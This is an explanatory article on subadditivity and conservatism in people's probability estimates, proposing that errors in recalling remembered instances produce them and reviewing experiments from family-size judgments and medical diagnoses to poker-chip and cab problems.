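# Subadditivity and Conservatism in Probability Estimates Made from Remembered Instances

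## What are subadditivity and conservatism, and how can memory supply a probability?

Subadditivity and conservatism are two regular ways in which people's probability estimates depart from probability theory. Subadditivity means that people's estimates for separate events add up, on average, to more than their estimate that one or the other will happen. For example, their estimates of the chance of rain and the chance of snow on some day add up to more than their estimate of the chance that either will fall. Conservatism is the tendency to overestimate the probability of very rare events and underestimate that of nearly certain ones.

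Psychologists have often taken such patterns as evidence that people do not reason by the rules of probability at all. Another explanation is that the patterns come from errors in memory. People often estimate a probability by recalling past cases and noting how many fit the description, so errors in recall carry over into the estimate.

### One hundred days of weather

Suppose a person remembers 100 days in one town, of which 50 were sunny, 25 cloudy but dry, 20 rainy and 5 snowy. Each day has exactly one of these labels, and the stored record of each day is called a memory trace. To judge the probability of rain on a random day, the person can count the rainy traces and divide by the total, which gives 20/100, or 0.20. Costello and Watts (2012) formalize this procedure in *Surprisingly Rational*. Each stored episode carries a flag, 1 if the event happened in it and 0 if it did not. The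 estimate is the number of flags the person reads as 1, divided by the number of episodes.

Costello and Watts define the "true" probability as the estimate a person would give with error-free recall, which is the proportion of instances in that person's own memory. Someone who has lived through an unusually wet year may therefore give an estimate of the chance of rain that is true in this sense but poorly reflects the climate.

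Sunny, cloudy, rainy and snowy form a partition, a division of an event into parts that cannot occur together and that jointly make up the event. These four parts cover every day, so the partition is exhaustive and the probabilities sum to 1. Rainy and snowy days form a partition of a smaller event, wet days. By the addition rule, the probabilities of the parts sum to the probability of the whole, so the probability of a wet day is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. The complement rule applies the addition rule to an event and its negation. If 25 days were wet, then 75 were dry, and 0.25 + 0.75 = 1.

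Events can also overlap. Say that 24 of the 100 days began with a dark sky and that 16 of those 24 turned rainy. Adding the 20 rainy days to the 24 dark mornings counts those 16 days twice, so the number of days with rain or a dark morning is 20 + 24 − 16 = 28. In general,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

"A and B" can never be more probable than A alone; for example, every rainy day with a dark morning is also a rainy day. A conditional probability is a proportion within a narrower set. It rained on 16 of the 24 days with dark mornings, so the probability of rain given a dark morning, written P(rain | dark), is 16/24, or about 0.67.

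Someone who answered every question by counting through the same 100 memory traces without error would obey all of these rules, even without knowing them. This makes memory a promising source of probabilities, and it makes people's departures from the rules puzzling.

### Estimates that do not add up

Here are the 100 days again, with a set of estimates invented for illustration. Take each one as the average of many answers.

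| Event | Days out of 100 | True probability | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cloudy but dry | 25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Rainy | 20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Snowy | 5 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Wet (rainy or snowy) | 25 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Dry (sunny or cloudy) | 75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The estimates for rain and snow sum to 0.40, but the estimate for wet weather is only 0.30. The four estimates for the exhaustive partition sum to 1.20 when they should sum to 1. Both are cases of subadditivity. The estimates would be superadditive if the same person had put rain at 0.15 and snow at 0.04, because the parts would then sum to 0.19, less than the 0.30 for the whole.

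Wet and dry, however, get 0.30 and 0.70, which sum to exactly 1. When estimates for an event and its negation sum to about 1 on average, psychologists call this binary complementarity. The estimates for two parts sum to 1 here but those for four do not, which fits the finding of Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, that judged probabilities are complementary for two alternatives and subadditive in general. Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026), in *The samplr package*, cite several studies that found exceptions, with estimates for an event and its negation adding up to more than 1.

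How the question divides the event also matters. In explicit unpacking, the person judges each part separately, for example by giving one estimate for rain and another for snow. In implicit unpacking, the person makes a single judgment of an event whose description lists some of its parts, such as "rain, snow or other wet weather."

Estimates are coherent when they relate to one another as probability theory requires. Coherence is a weaker requirement than accuracy. A person who puts rain at 0.60, snow at 0.10 and wet weather at 0.70 is coherent but, given these 100 days, badly wrong. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013), first published in 1968, describes a probability as the degree to which "a somewhat idealized person" believes a statement, and this person is idealized in that their probabilities add up.

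Incoherent estimates can lose a bettor money. Suppose someone treats the estimates in the table as fair prices for tickets that pay 1 if the event happens. This person will buy a ticket on rain for 0.26 and one on snow for 0.14, and sell a ticket on wet weather for 0.30. The payouts cancel whatever the weather, so the person loses 0.10, having spent 0.40 and received 0.30.

### Two things called conservatism

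The table also shows conservatism, which in this first sense means that single estimates are less extreme than the true probabilities. Snow has a true probability of 0.05 but an estimate of 0.14, and dry weather has a true probability of 0.75 but an estimate of 0.70. Costello and Watts describe the gap between true and estimated probability as small near 0.5 and growing toward 0 and 1.

The older sense concerns changes of mind. Before the person looks out of the window, the only guide to today's rain is the base rate, meaning how common rain is in general: 0.20. Then the person sees a dark sky. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the person should now hold:

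P(rain | dark) = P(rain) × P(dark | rain) / P(dark) = 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.24 ≈ 0.67,

where 0.80 is the share of the 20 rainy days that began dark and 0.24 is the share of all days that did. It is the same 16 out of 24 as before, reached by another road. The probability before the evidence is the prior and the one after it is the posterior. Someone who moves from 0.20 only to 0.40 has moved in the right direction and stopped too early. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found that people usually do this: the difference between their prior and posterior estimates was smaller than Bayes' theorem prescribes. Edwards's rough summary of such research was that it takes two to five observations to do the work of one.

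The two senses of conservatism can pull estimates toward different values, though they are easy to confuse because both describe estimates that are too timid. Suppose that 8 of the 100 mornings had a hard frost and that it snowed on 4 of those 8, so the probability of snow given frost is 0.50. A person who starts from the base rate of 0.05 and stops at 0.20 is conservative in the second sense, but their estimate is further from the middle of the scale than the correct answer is. A pull toward one half would have left an estimate of 0.50 unchanged.

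### Random error, bias and small samples

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Noise in Cognition* that someone asked twice how probable an event is will often give two different answers, even after learning nothing new in between. If the true probability of snow is 0.05, for example, five answers might be 0.02, 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.08. Only the third is correct, but the average is exactly 0.05, and this kind of scatter around the true value is called random error. Bias is a shift of the average away from the true value. The average of 0.14 in the table is biased upward by 0.09.

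Costello and Watts argue that the usual view of random error is mistaken for errors of recall. In the usual model, as Sanborn and colleagues describe it, a response is a fixed function of the question plus a random quantity with a mean of zero. Errors above and below cancel, so the average of many answers approaches the value given by the fixed function. On this view, random error could make estimates messy but not subadditive or conservative on average. Costello and Watts quote Shafir and LeBoeuf's phrase for it, "nothing more than error variance centered around a normative response". Calling the error "centered" assumes that it is as likely to push an estimate up as down, which is an assumption about where the error enters and needs an argument.

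There is one kind of chance variation for which the cancelling does hold. Nobody goes through all the relevant memories before answering. Suppose the person draws N traces at random, independently of one another, and counts how many fit. Write p for the true proportion. A single draw scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, so its mean is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Adding N independent draws multiplies both mean and variance by N. Dividing the total by N, to turn a count into a proportion, divides the mean by N and the variance by N². The counted proportion therefore has

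mean = p and variance = p(1 − p)/N.

The mean estimate does not depend on N. If the probability of snow is 0.05 and each estimate uses ten draws, about 60% of samples contain no snowy day and yield an estimate of 0, about 32% contain one and yield 0.10, and the rest yield 0.20 or more. No sample of ten can produce the right answer, but the average over many samples is 0.05. This variation from consulting only a few instances is sampling noise. Because it leaves each average estimate at the true value, the averages still obey the addition rule, and sampling noise alone produces neither subadditivity nor conservatism in the average. However, any single set of answers, each from a fresh sample, will usually be incoherent.

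The variance formula predicts that estimates vary most at p = 0.5 and not at all at 0 and 1. Sanborn and colleagues report that the variability of repeated probability judgments does peak near the middle of the scale, both when people judge the share of shapes on a screen and when they answer from memory about things like rain on a random day in England. That fits a process of counting, but does not fit well with a fixed amount of error added to a finished estimate. The formula simplifies by assuming that samples are independent. Remembering one downpour can bring back another, and estimates from such correlated samples vary more than the formula predicts.

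Small samples also don't justify confident answers. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) note in *The Bayesian Sampler* that Jacob Bernoulli, a founder of probability theory, thought more than 25,000 observations were needed for odds of 1,000 to 1 that an estimate lies within 0.02 of the true value. Modern approximations reduce the worst-case number to around 7,000, still far more than anyone recalls before answering a question about the weather.

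A person with a small sample can combine it with prior beliefs instead of reporting the raw proportion. Zhu and colleagues use the example of a fairground game in which players throw balls at a coconut. Someone who remembers only one throw, a successful one, would estimate the chance of success as 1 by counting alone. It seems more sensible to start by allowing that the chance might be anything, and to let the one success shift that opinion. This starting opinion is also a prior, but a prior over a proportion, which spreads belief over all the values the unknown chance could have. If every value from 0 to 1 starts out equally credible, Bayes' theorem implies that the best estimate is the proportion found after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the sample. One success in one throw then gives 2/3, and ten days without snow give a 1/12 chance of snow instead of 0.

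An estimate of this kind is statistically biased, meaning that its long-run average differs from the true value. It can still usually be closer to the true value than the raw count is, so this bias is not necessarily a fault in the reasoning.

### Where the idea of judging by recalled instances comes from

Research on how well people judge frequencies predates these models. In a typical experiment, people see a list in which some words recur, then say how often a given word appeared. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, cite work by Hintzman and Block showing that people retain some information about the separate occurrences of a repeated item, and note that people are generally quite accurate about relative frequencies. Hasher and Zacks (1984), in *Automatic processing of fundamental information*, argued that people automatically store how often things happen, and that instructions,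 practice, age and ability usually make no difference to this process.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed the availability heuristic, in which a person judges how frequent or probable something is by how easily instances come to mind. This is reasonable because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when something other than frequency makes instances easy to recall. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is much easier to think of words that begin with K than words that have K in third place.

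In another of their studies, people listened to lists of 39 names, with 19 very famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. One group of listeners recalled on average 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 listeners judged which sex had more names, and 80 of them wrongly picked the sex with the very famous names. Someone who counted the recalled names perfectly would still have put the very famous group at 59% of the list, when it was 49%, because those names were recalled more often.

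Availability in the original sense concerns how easily instances come to mind, and Tversky and Kahneman stress that a person can gauge this ease without retrieving a single instance. The models of Costello and Watts and of Zhu and colleagues are narrower because they assume that people actually count instances, though for Zhu and colleagues the instances may be imagined as well as remembered. Uneven retrieval produces errors with no fixed direction, since it raises the estimate for whatever comes readily to mind, whether it is common or rare. Subadditivity and conservatism are much more regular, which suggests a cause that does not depend on the particular things people are asked about.

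Recall error is one possible explanation for subadditivity and conservatism. It occurs when a person mistakes a remembered instance for a non-instance, or the reverse, such as occasionally counting a rainy day as a dry one. Can a small error, equally likely in either direction, produce both patterns in people who otherwise count correctly? And does it explain them better than a deliberate adjustment for small samples or a reliance on something other than counting?

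## What have experiments found about subadditivity?

The weather estimates above are fictional, but psychologists have found subadditivity in real estimates on subjects from family size to survival after a heart attack. The finding is well enough established that *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) lists subadditivity among the biases that seem to count against every purely probabilistic model of judgment.

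In many of the experiments, researchers randomly divide people into groups, ask each group about a different part of a partition, and add up the groups' average estimates. Each person answers only one question, so no individual gives an incoherent set of answers. But because the groups are random, their averages for an exhaustive partition would sum to about 1 if people's probabilities were coherent on average. Using separate groups also keeps people from seeing all the parts together and lowering their answers to make them add up to 100%.

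### Family sizes and causes of death

Tversky and Koehler used this design in the 1994 paper that introduced support theory, the view that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. They asked 196 Stanford undergraduates to write down the last digit of their telephone number and then estimate the percentage of married couples in the United States with exactly that many children, offering $10 each to the three most accurate students. The average estimates for the ten family sizes, from 0 to 9 children, summed to 1.99. The correct total is slightly below 1, since a few couples have ten or more children. The medians summed to 1.80, so a few extreme guesses cannot explain the excess.

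The students knew that their question depended only on their own telephone number, so it gave no hint about the answer. If a researcher had chosen the question, a sensible person asked how many couples have five children might have taken it as a hint that five is fairly common, and answered accordingly.

The estimates for 0, 1, 2 and 3 children were each above 0.25, and these four alone summed to 1.45. The excess therefore doesn't come only from small overestimates of the uncommon family sizes, which make up most of the ten.

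The students overestimated every family size except 0, and they were furthest off for 2, the most common size. This doesn't fit well with the idea that estimates are pulled toward one half, because such a pull would raise the rarest sizes most. One possible reason is that the students probably knew many married couples as the parents of their friends, and those couples are never childless. Remembering these couples would raise the estimate for two children and lower the estimate for none. It would not explain the total of 1.99, though, because overrepresenting some family sizes in memory means underrepresenting others.

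Tversky and Koehler also compared estimates for a smaller event, death from natural causes, with estimates for its parts. The average estimates were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, a total of 73%. These three categories cover all natural causes, but people who judged natural causes as a single category put them at 58%.

Subadditivity was weaker in their data when people judged frequencies (what share of a group fits a description) than when they judged the probability of a single case. The family-size question asked for frequencies and still produced a total near 2, so the wording of the question can explain only part of the effect.

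### Fault trees and diagnoses

The idea that splitting a category makes it seem larger is older than support theory. Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. A tree for a car that won't start, for example, might have branches for the battery, the fuel supply and the ignition. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) found that people considered a branch more important when it was split in two.

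They also found that people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, so a fuller description does not seem to be enough by itself. Splitting one item into two had a larger effect.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) looked for the same effect in doctors, who estimate probabilities as part of their job. They gave 59 house officers (junior hospital doctors) at Stanford a description of a 22-year-old actress with 12 hours of pain in the lower right abdomen, whose last normal period had been four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above." The other half's list also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers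 told everyone that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add to 100%.

That instruction prevents a total above 100%, so any effect must appear in how the doctors divide the 100%. "None of the above" on the short list covers the same possibilities as four items on the long list: the three extra diagnoses and the remaining "none of the above." Doctors with the short list gave it 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the four items a combined 69%. Most of the additional 19 points came from gastroenteritis, which fell from 31% to 16%.

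Redelmeier and colleagues think that the longer list either reminded doctors of diseases they had overlooked or drew attention to diseases they had already considered. Overlooking a disease would be a failure of retrieval, because a doctor who does not think of pelvic inflammatory disease will not recall any patients who had it, and so will assign too low a probability to the category that contains it.

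### One heart attack, judged four ways and two ways

Forgetting cannot explain the next result so easily. Redelmeier and colleagues described a 67-year-old retired farmer, just admitted with a heart attack, to 52 expert physicians at Tel Aviv University. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, which between them cover every possible length of survival. The average estimates were:

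| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dying during this admission | 14% |
| Surviving the admission but dying within a year | 26% |
| Living more than one year but less than ten | 55% |
| Surviving more than ten years | 69% |

The total is 164%, with a 95% confidence interval from 134% to 194%. The last two outcomes alone add up to 124%, although a patient cannot both die within ten years and live longer than that. The physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so they had little reason to read their own question as a hint. It is also hard to believe that physicians asked about survival beyond ten years had forgotten that patients can die sooner. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attributed the excess to attention instead of memory, arguing that the question draws attention to one part of a continuous timeline and away from the rest.

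Redelmeier and colleagues also tested a simpler explanation, that people overestimate whatever a researcher asks them to judge. If so, estimates for an event and its negation should also sum to more than 100%. The researchers gave the farmer's case to 149 fourth-year medical students at the University of Toronto. Half judged the probability that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half judged the probability that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%, with a confidence interval from 94% to 104%. The comparison with the 164% total for the four-way question isn't perfect, since experienced physicians answered that one, but the difference is large.

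Binary complementarity can hold even when both estimates are biased. The students' estimates added up to 99%, but their 21% for death in hospital was too high, since even the physicians' average of 14% was above the frequency reported in the medical literature. The students' estimate for survival must therefore have been too low by about the same amount. Both estimates were closer to the middle of the scale than the published rates, which is conservatism in the first sense described earlier, and the two errors cancelled in the sum.

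Costello and Watts describe the summed estimates for an event and its complement as normally distributed around 1, so a particular pair will usually miss 1, about equally often on either side. Support theory assumes that the two estimates sum to 1, so it cannot explain why people should follow this rule.

Some experiments have found exceptions to near-additivity for two parts, even in average judgments. Some sums were above 1, as mentioned earlier, and Macchi, Osherson and Krantz (1999) found sums below 1. These exceptions suggest that near-additivity for two parts is a strong tendency that doesn't always hold. A theory would be wrong if it required the two judgments to sum to 1 under all conditions, or if it predicted that they sum to much more than 1.

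### Patients invented for the laboratory

In all of these experiments, the researchers could not know what their participants remembered, such as which families the Stanford students had met or which patients the Tel Aviv physicians had treated. An explanation based on remembered instances is easier to test if the researcher supplies the instances. Koehler (1998) did this in *Probability Judgement in Three-category Classification Learning* by teaching people to diagnose fictional strains of flu.

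Participants saw the charts of 240 simulated patients, one at a time. Each chart showed which of four symptoms the patient had (chills, cough, headache and sore throat), and each patient had one of three equally likely flu strains, which Koehler numbered. The participant guessed the strain and then learned the right answer. Each symptom taken alone pointed to one strain. About 60% of patients with the symptom had that strain, and about 20% had each of the other two.

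In the first experiment, 16 members of a research unit's volunteer panel then judged what percentage of patients with a given pattern of symptoms would have a given strain. Each of four symptoms could be present or absent, which made 16 patterns, and with three strains there were 48 judgments. Every participant made all 48 in random order, so unlike in the family-size study, the same people judged all the parts.

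The participants had learned the task well. They guessed correctly for 39% of the first 60 patients, slightly better than the third expected by chance, and for about 60% of later patients. Their average judgments had a correlation of 0.93 with the correct percentages. Yet their judgments for the three strains summed to 120% on average. This is possible because a correlation measures whether estimates rise and fall with the true values, and it stays the same if every estimate is too high by the same amount.

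Koehler designed the experiments partly to address a rival explanation of such biases. Gigerenzer, Juslin and other psychologists had argued that people learn from everyday life which clues to trust, and that many biases appear only because researchers choose unrepresentative questions on which those clues mislead. Koehler's participants learned the clues during the experiment, so no such mismatch with everyday life could arise.

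Participants in the first experiment gave their percentages only after the training had ended. The second experiment tested whether people who judged during training, with feedback on every patient, would notice that their estimates were too high and correct them. Thirty-one students at University College London gave a probability for one strain on each of the 240 training patients, and after each judgment they learned which strain that patient had. Three groups judged different strains for the same patient, so Koehler could add up the groups' averages. Over the last 180 patients the totals averaged 124%, and they exceeded 100% for all 16 patterns, so the feedback did not reduce the excess.

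In the harder third experiment, sixteen undergraduates at the University of Waterloo learned from charts with five symptoms, two of which carried no information about the strain. They guessed correctly for only 47% of the training patients, and their totals averaged 142%. Koehler suggests that the extra symptom may have given people a greater sense of conflict or uncertainty.

Conflict between symptoms made a difference in all three experiments. In some patterns the symptoms pointed to one strain or none, and in others they pointed to two or more.

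| Average total for the three strains | Symptoms point to one strain or none | Symptoms point to two or more strains |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 107% | 128% |
| Second experiment | 115% | 132% |
| Third experiment | 135% | 150% |

Koehler's explanation is that people see more easily how mixed evidence supports the strain they are asked about than how it supports the other strains. For example, if a patient has a cough that points to strain 1 and a headache that points to strain 2, a participant notices the cough when asked about strain 1 and the headache when asked about strain 2.

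Koehler also tested whether the excess grows with how often a symptom appeared during training. In the first experiment, the sum of the three parts fell from 116% for patients with only the most common symptom to 93% for those with only the rarest. The second experiment found no such effect for single symptoms, and the third found only weak signs of one. Koehler's longer report, *Probability Judgment in Three-Category Classification Learning* (2000), covers five experiments, in which judgments of frequency and of probability were both subadditive and conflict again had a reliable effect.

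This task is especially useful for testing a memory account because the right answers are proportions among instances that the participants have just seen, so odd personal experience cannot explain the excess. Forgotten possibilities may explain it for the doctors with the short list, but they cannot here, because the same three strains came up on every trial.

The experiments do not show that participants consulted the instances. After 240 patients, a person might remember individual charts or might only have a sense of which symptoms go with which strain. Each pattern had on average only 15 patients in the first two experiments and 7 or 8 in the third, so anyone who answered by recall probably had to draw on patients whose charts were similar but not identical.

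### Two parts, three parts, ten parts

The sums from these experiments can be set side by side.

| Experiment | Number of parts | Sum of average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and colleagues, surviving or dying in hospital | 2 | 0.99 |
| Koehler, first experiment | 3 | 1.20 |
| Koehler, second experiment | 3 | 1.24 |
| Koehler, third experiment | 3 | 1.42 |
| Redelmeier and colleagues, length of survival | 4 | 1.64 |
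| Tversky and Koehler, number of children | 10 | 1.99 |

The sum rises with the number of parts, but the comparison is rough because the rows differ in people, subject matter and wording. Three-part sums range from 1.20 to 1.42, and the evidence matters even with the same number of parts, since conflicting and consistent symptoms give different sums. The sum does not grow in proportion to the number of parts. Going from four parts to ten adds only 0.35, which is less than going from three to four adds in two of Koehler's three experiments.

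The evidence is cleaner when only the number of parts changes. Dividing one item into four raised its share by 19 points in the actress's case, and estimates from people who saw a fault tree with a divided branch shifted in the same direction. Costello and Watts, summarizing the wider literature, write that the gap between the summed estimates for the parts and the estimate for the whole reliably grows with the number of parts.

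An explanation of subadditivity therefore has to account for both why estimates for an event and its negation sum to about 1 and why estimates for three or more parts sum to more than 1, with the excess growing as the number of parts increases. A general habit of guessing high would inflate the sum for three or more parts, but also for two. Errors that cancel on average would keep the two-part sum at about 1, but the estimates for the ten family sizes would then also have summed to about 1 instead of 1.99.

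## What have experiments found about conservatism, and toward what value are estimates pulled?

The Toronto students who judged the farmer's heart attack overestimated his chance of dying in hospital and underestimated his chance of surviving. Experiments on many other subjects have found the same conservatism, but their results are less consistent about the value toward which estimates are pulled.

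### Letters and causes of death

In 1953 the psychologist Fred Attneave had people estimate how often each letter occurs in English text. They overestimated the frequency of rare letters and underestimated that of common ones. *Individual Differences in the Perception of Probability* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2021) cites similar results for dots of different colors, sequences of letters and the relative lengths of sounds. Players of a video game also overestimated the probability of rare events in the game and underestimated that of common ones (Costello and Watts, 2018, *Probability Theory Plus Noise*).

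The best-known data come from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, in which Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked 74 people how many Americans die each year from each of 40 causes. To give a sense of scale, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution kills 1,000. The averages below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few enormous guesses.

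| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate, group told 50,000 motor vehicle deaths | Average estimate, group told 1,000 electrocutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Appendicitis | 902 | 880 | 416 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

People ranked the causes of death roughly correctly, but their estimates covered too narrow a range. Heart disease killed 369,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimate for heart disease was only 68 times its estimate for botulism. That group overestimated causes that kill fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the others, while the second group switched from overestimating to underestimating at about 250. The first group gave higher estimates than the second for 34 of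 the 41 causes, which suggests that people started from the number they were given and adjusted too little.

Neither 800 nor 250 is close to half of the population or half of all deaths. Stroke killed about 0.1% of a population of 205 million and accounted for roughly 11% of all deaths. A pull toward one half of either total would have made people's estimates for stroke too high, but they were 20 to 40 times too low. The letter estimates raise the same problem. Even e, the most common letter, makes up only about an eighth of English text, so a pull toward one half should have made its estimate too high.

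Costello and Watts list the causes-of-death results among the evidence for a pull toward the center of the probability scale. People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, which fits such a pull, but the point where overestimation changes to underestimation is not at the center. One possible defense of their reading is that people gave counts, on a scale with no upper limit, and such answers need not behave like probabilities.

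Both groups also gave higher estimates for floods, tornadoes and accidents than for other causes of similar frequency, and lower estimates for diabetes, asthma and heart disease. Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed these errors partly to uneven exposure. In 184 days of a local newspaper, they found reports of 278 deaths by homicide and 29 by suicide, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Pachur's (2024) *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds* disputes the conclusion that people overestimate dramatic causes in particular. The general compression of estimates does not depend on this dispute.

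The amount of compression varied with the subject. In another experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people which of two things was more frequent, and how many times more frequent it was. For pairs of English words, the estimated ratios grew about as fast as the true ones (a slope of 1.03 on logarithmic scales, where 1 means no compression). The slope was 0.84 for occupations, and for causes of death people tended to underestimate ratios larger than 50 to 1. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from exposure, since people encounter many thousands of words a day and very few deaths.

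### Revising an opinion one chip at a time

Conservatism in the second sense, how far people revise an opinion, is clearest in experiments with bags of poker chips. One bag holds 70 red chips and 30 black ones, and the other holds 30 red and 70 black. Someone picks a bag by tossing a coin and draws 12 chips from it, replacing each before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are black. Participants then estimate the probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag.

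The coin toss makes the starting odds 1 to 1. A red chip is 0.70/0.30, or 7/3, times as likely to come from the mostly red bag as from the other, so each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3. Each black chip multiplies them by 3/7. Four of the red chips therefore cancel the four black ones, and the odds become

(7/3)⁸ × (3/7)⁴ = (7/3)⁴ ≈ 29.6 to 1,

which is a probability of 29.6/30.6, or about 0.97. Edwards reported that people typically answer between 0.7 and 0.8.

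A probability of 0.7, or odds of 7 to 3, is correct after a single red chip. A probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, would be correct after about 1.6 red chips. People thus treat a surplus of four red chips as if it were a surplus of one or two. This agrees with Edwards's rule that people need two to five observations to change their opinion as much as one observation should.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to measure separately how much weight people give to the evidence and to the prior:

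log posterior odds = a × log likelihood ratio + b × log prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other, here 29.6. A person who follows Bayes' theorem has a = 1 and b = 1. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* describes a meta-analysis of such tasks in which both weights were below 1, with b close to 1 and a clearly lower. In the poker chip task the prior odds are even, so their logarithm is 0 and b has no effect. Answers between 0.7 and 0.8 correspond to values of a between about 0.25 and 0.4.

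The same textbook derives this pattern from the assumption that changing one's mind takes effort. Suppose that the effort grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old opinion and the new one (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), and that a person trades accuracy against effort at a rate λ. The best compromise is then Bayes' theorem with the likelihood raised to the power 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 2 the power is 1/3, so the odds in the poker chip problem become 29.6^(1/3), or about 3.1 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.76. The match with Edwards's range is weak evidence, because λ was chosen here to produce it. A better test is whether people ever react too strongly to evidence. On this account they should not, because the power can never exceed 1.

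Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, in research whose abstract Lewis (2024) reproduces in *Learn From It*, found that people infer too much from weak signals and too little from strong ones, in settings that included abstract experiments and sports betting markets. If the two bags held 55 and 45 red chips instead of 70 and 30, one red chip should move a person's estimate from 0.50 only to 0.55, so an answer of 0.60 would be overinference. The researchers assume that people know which way to revise an opinion but are unsure how far. Revisions that should be small then come out too large, and revisions that should be large come out too small, which looks like conservatism applied to the size of the revision.

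### When people ignore the base rate

Other problems with the same mathematical structure produce the opposite error. Kopp (2025), in *Cognitive biases as Bayesian probability weighting in context*, analyzed answers that 48 people, nearly all of them students, gave at the University of Konstanz in 1988. One set of problems concerned urns. For example, 15% of the urns are blue and 85% are green, and a blue ball makes up 80% of draws from a blue urn and 20% of draws from a green one. Someone draws a blue ball from an unknown urn. The probability that the urn is blue is

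(0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) ≈ 0.41,

and after three blue balls in a row it is 0.92.

The other set used the "cab problem" of Tversky and Kahneman. A cab has been in a hit-and-run accident in a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. A witness who identifies colors correctly 80% of the time says that the cab was blue. The numbers and the right answers are the same as for the urns, with witnesses in place of balls. Kopp varied the figures, so the table gives averages over the versions. Half of the problems asked for a probability, and the other half asked the same question in terms of how often something would happen in the long run.

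| Problem | Correct answer | Average answer, probability wording | Average answer, frequency wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urn, one ball | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Urn, three balls | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Cab, one witness | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Cab, three witnesses | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

With the urns, two more blue balls should have moved the answer from 0.38 to 0.88, but people's answers barely changed. With the cabs, people adjusted their estimates much too far in response to a single witness, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. This happened partly because people repeated the witness's reliability as their answer. In the one-witness problem with probability wording, 60% gave an answer within 0.03 of that reliability, and only 2% came that close to the correct answer.

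For a single ball, the average answer was about right even though many individual answers were wrong. In the probability wording, about 35% of answers were close to the base rate, 29% were close to the correct answer and 25% were close to the share of blue balls in a blue urn. The first and third groups erred in opposite directions, so their errors roughly cancelled.

Ignoring the base rate amounts to treating the two cab companies as equally likely to be at fault. With a prior of 0.50 for each, Bayes' theorem gives (0.50 × 0.80)/(0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 0.80, which is the witness's reliability. People therefore answer the cab problem as if their prior had been pulled from 0.15 to 0.50. In the urn problem with three balls, their answers stay close to the prior.

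Kopp attributes the difference to limited attention. Urns look like games of chance and draw attention to the base rate, while an eyewitness draws attention to the testimony. In Kopp's model the weights a and b in the formula above must sum to 1, so more attention to one source of information means less to the other. The model is hard to reconcile with the meta-analysis, in which b was close to 1 and a was well above 0, and with Kopp's own urn data. Converted to log odds, the average answers in those data require a weight on the base rate of about 0.58 after one ball and about 0.79 after three, although the setting was an urn both times.

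### The same forecasts can look timid or bold

Experiments with bags and urns found that people's probability estimates were too conservative, but calibration research, in which people answer questions and say how confident they are in each answer, has found overconfidence. When people say they are 90% sure, they are typically right between 70% and 80% of the time.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, showed that the same data can yield both results. Researchers who study the revision of opinion fix the true probability and average the estimates people give for it, while calibration researchers fix the estimate and count how often the event happens. When estimates contain random error, the first method produces underconfidence, or conservatism, and the second produces overconfidence.

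Suppose a forecaster estimates the chance of rain on each of 300 days. The true probability is 0.1 on 100 of the days, 0.5 on another 100 and 0.9 on the remaining 100. The forecaster usually recognizes which kind of day it is but sometimes mistakes it for a neighboring kind.

| | Forecast of 0.1 | Forecast of 0.5 | Forecast of 0.9 | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability 0.1 | 70 days | 30 days | 0 days | 0.22 |
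| True probability 0.5 | 20 days | 60 days | 20 days | 0.50 |
| True probability 0.9 | 0 days | 30 days | 70 days | 0.78 |
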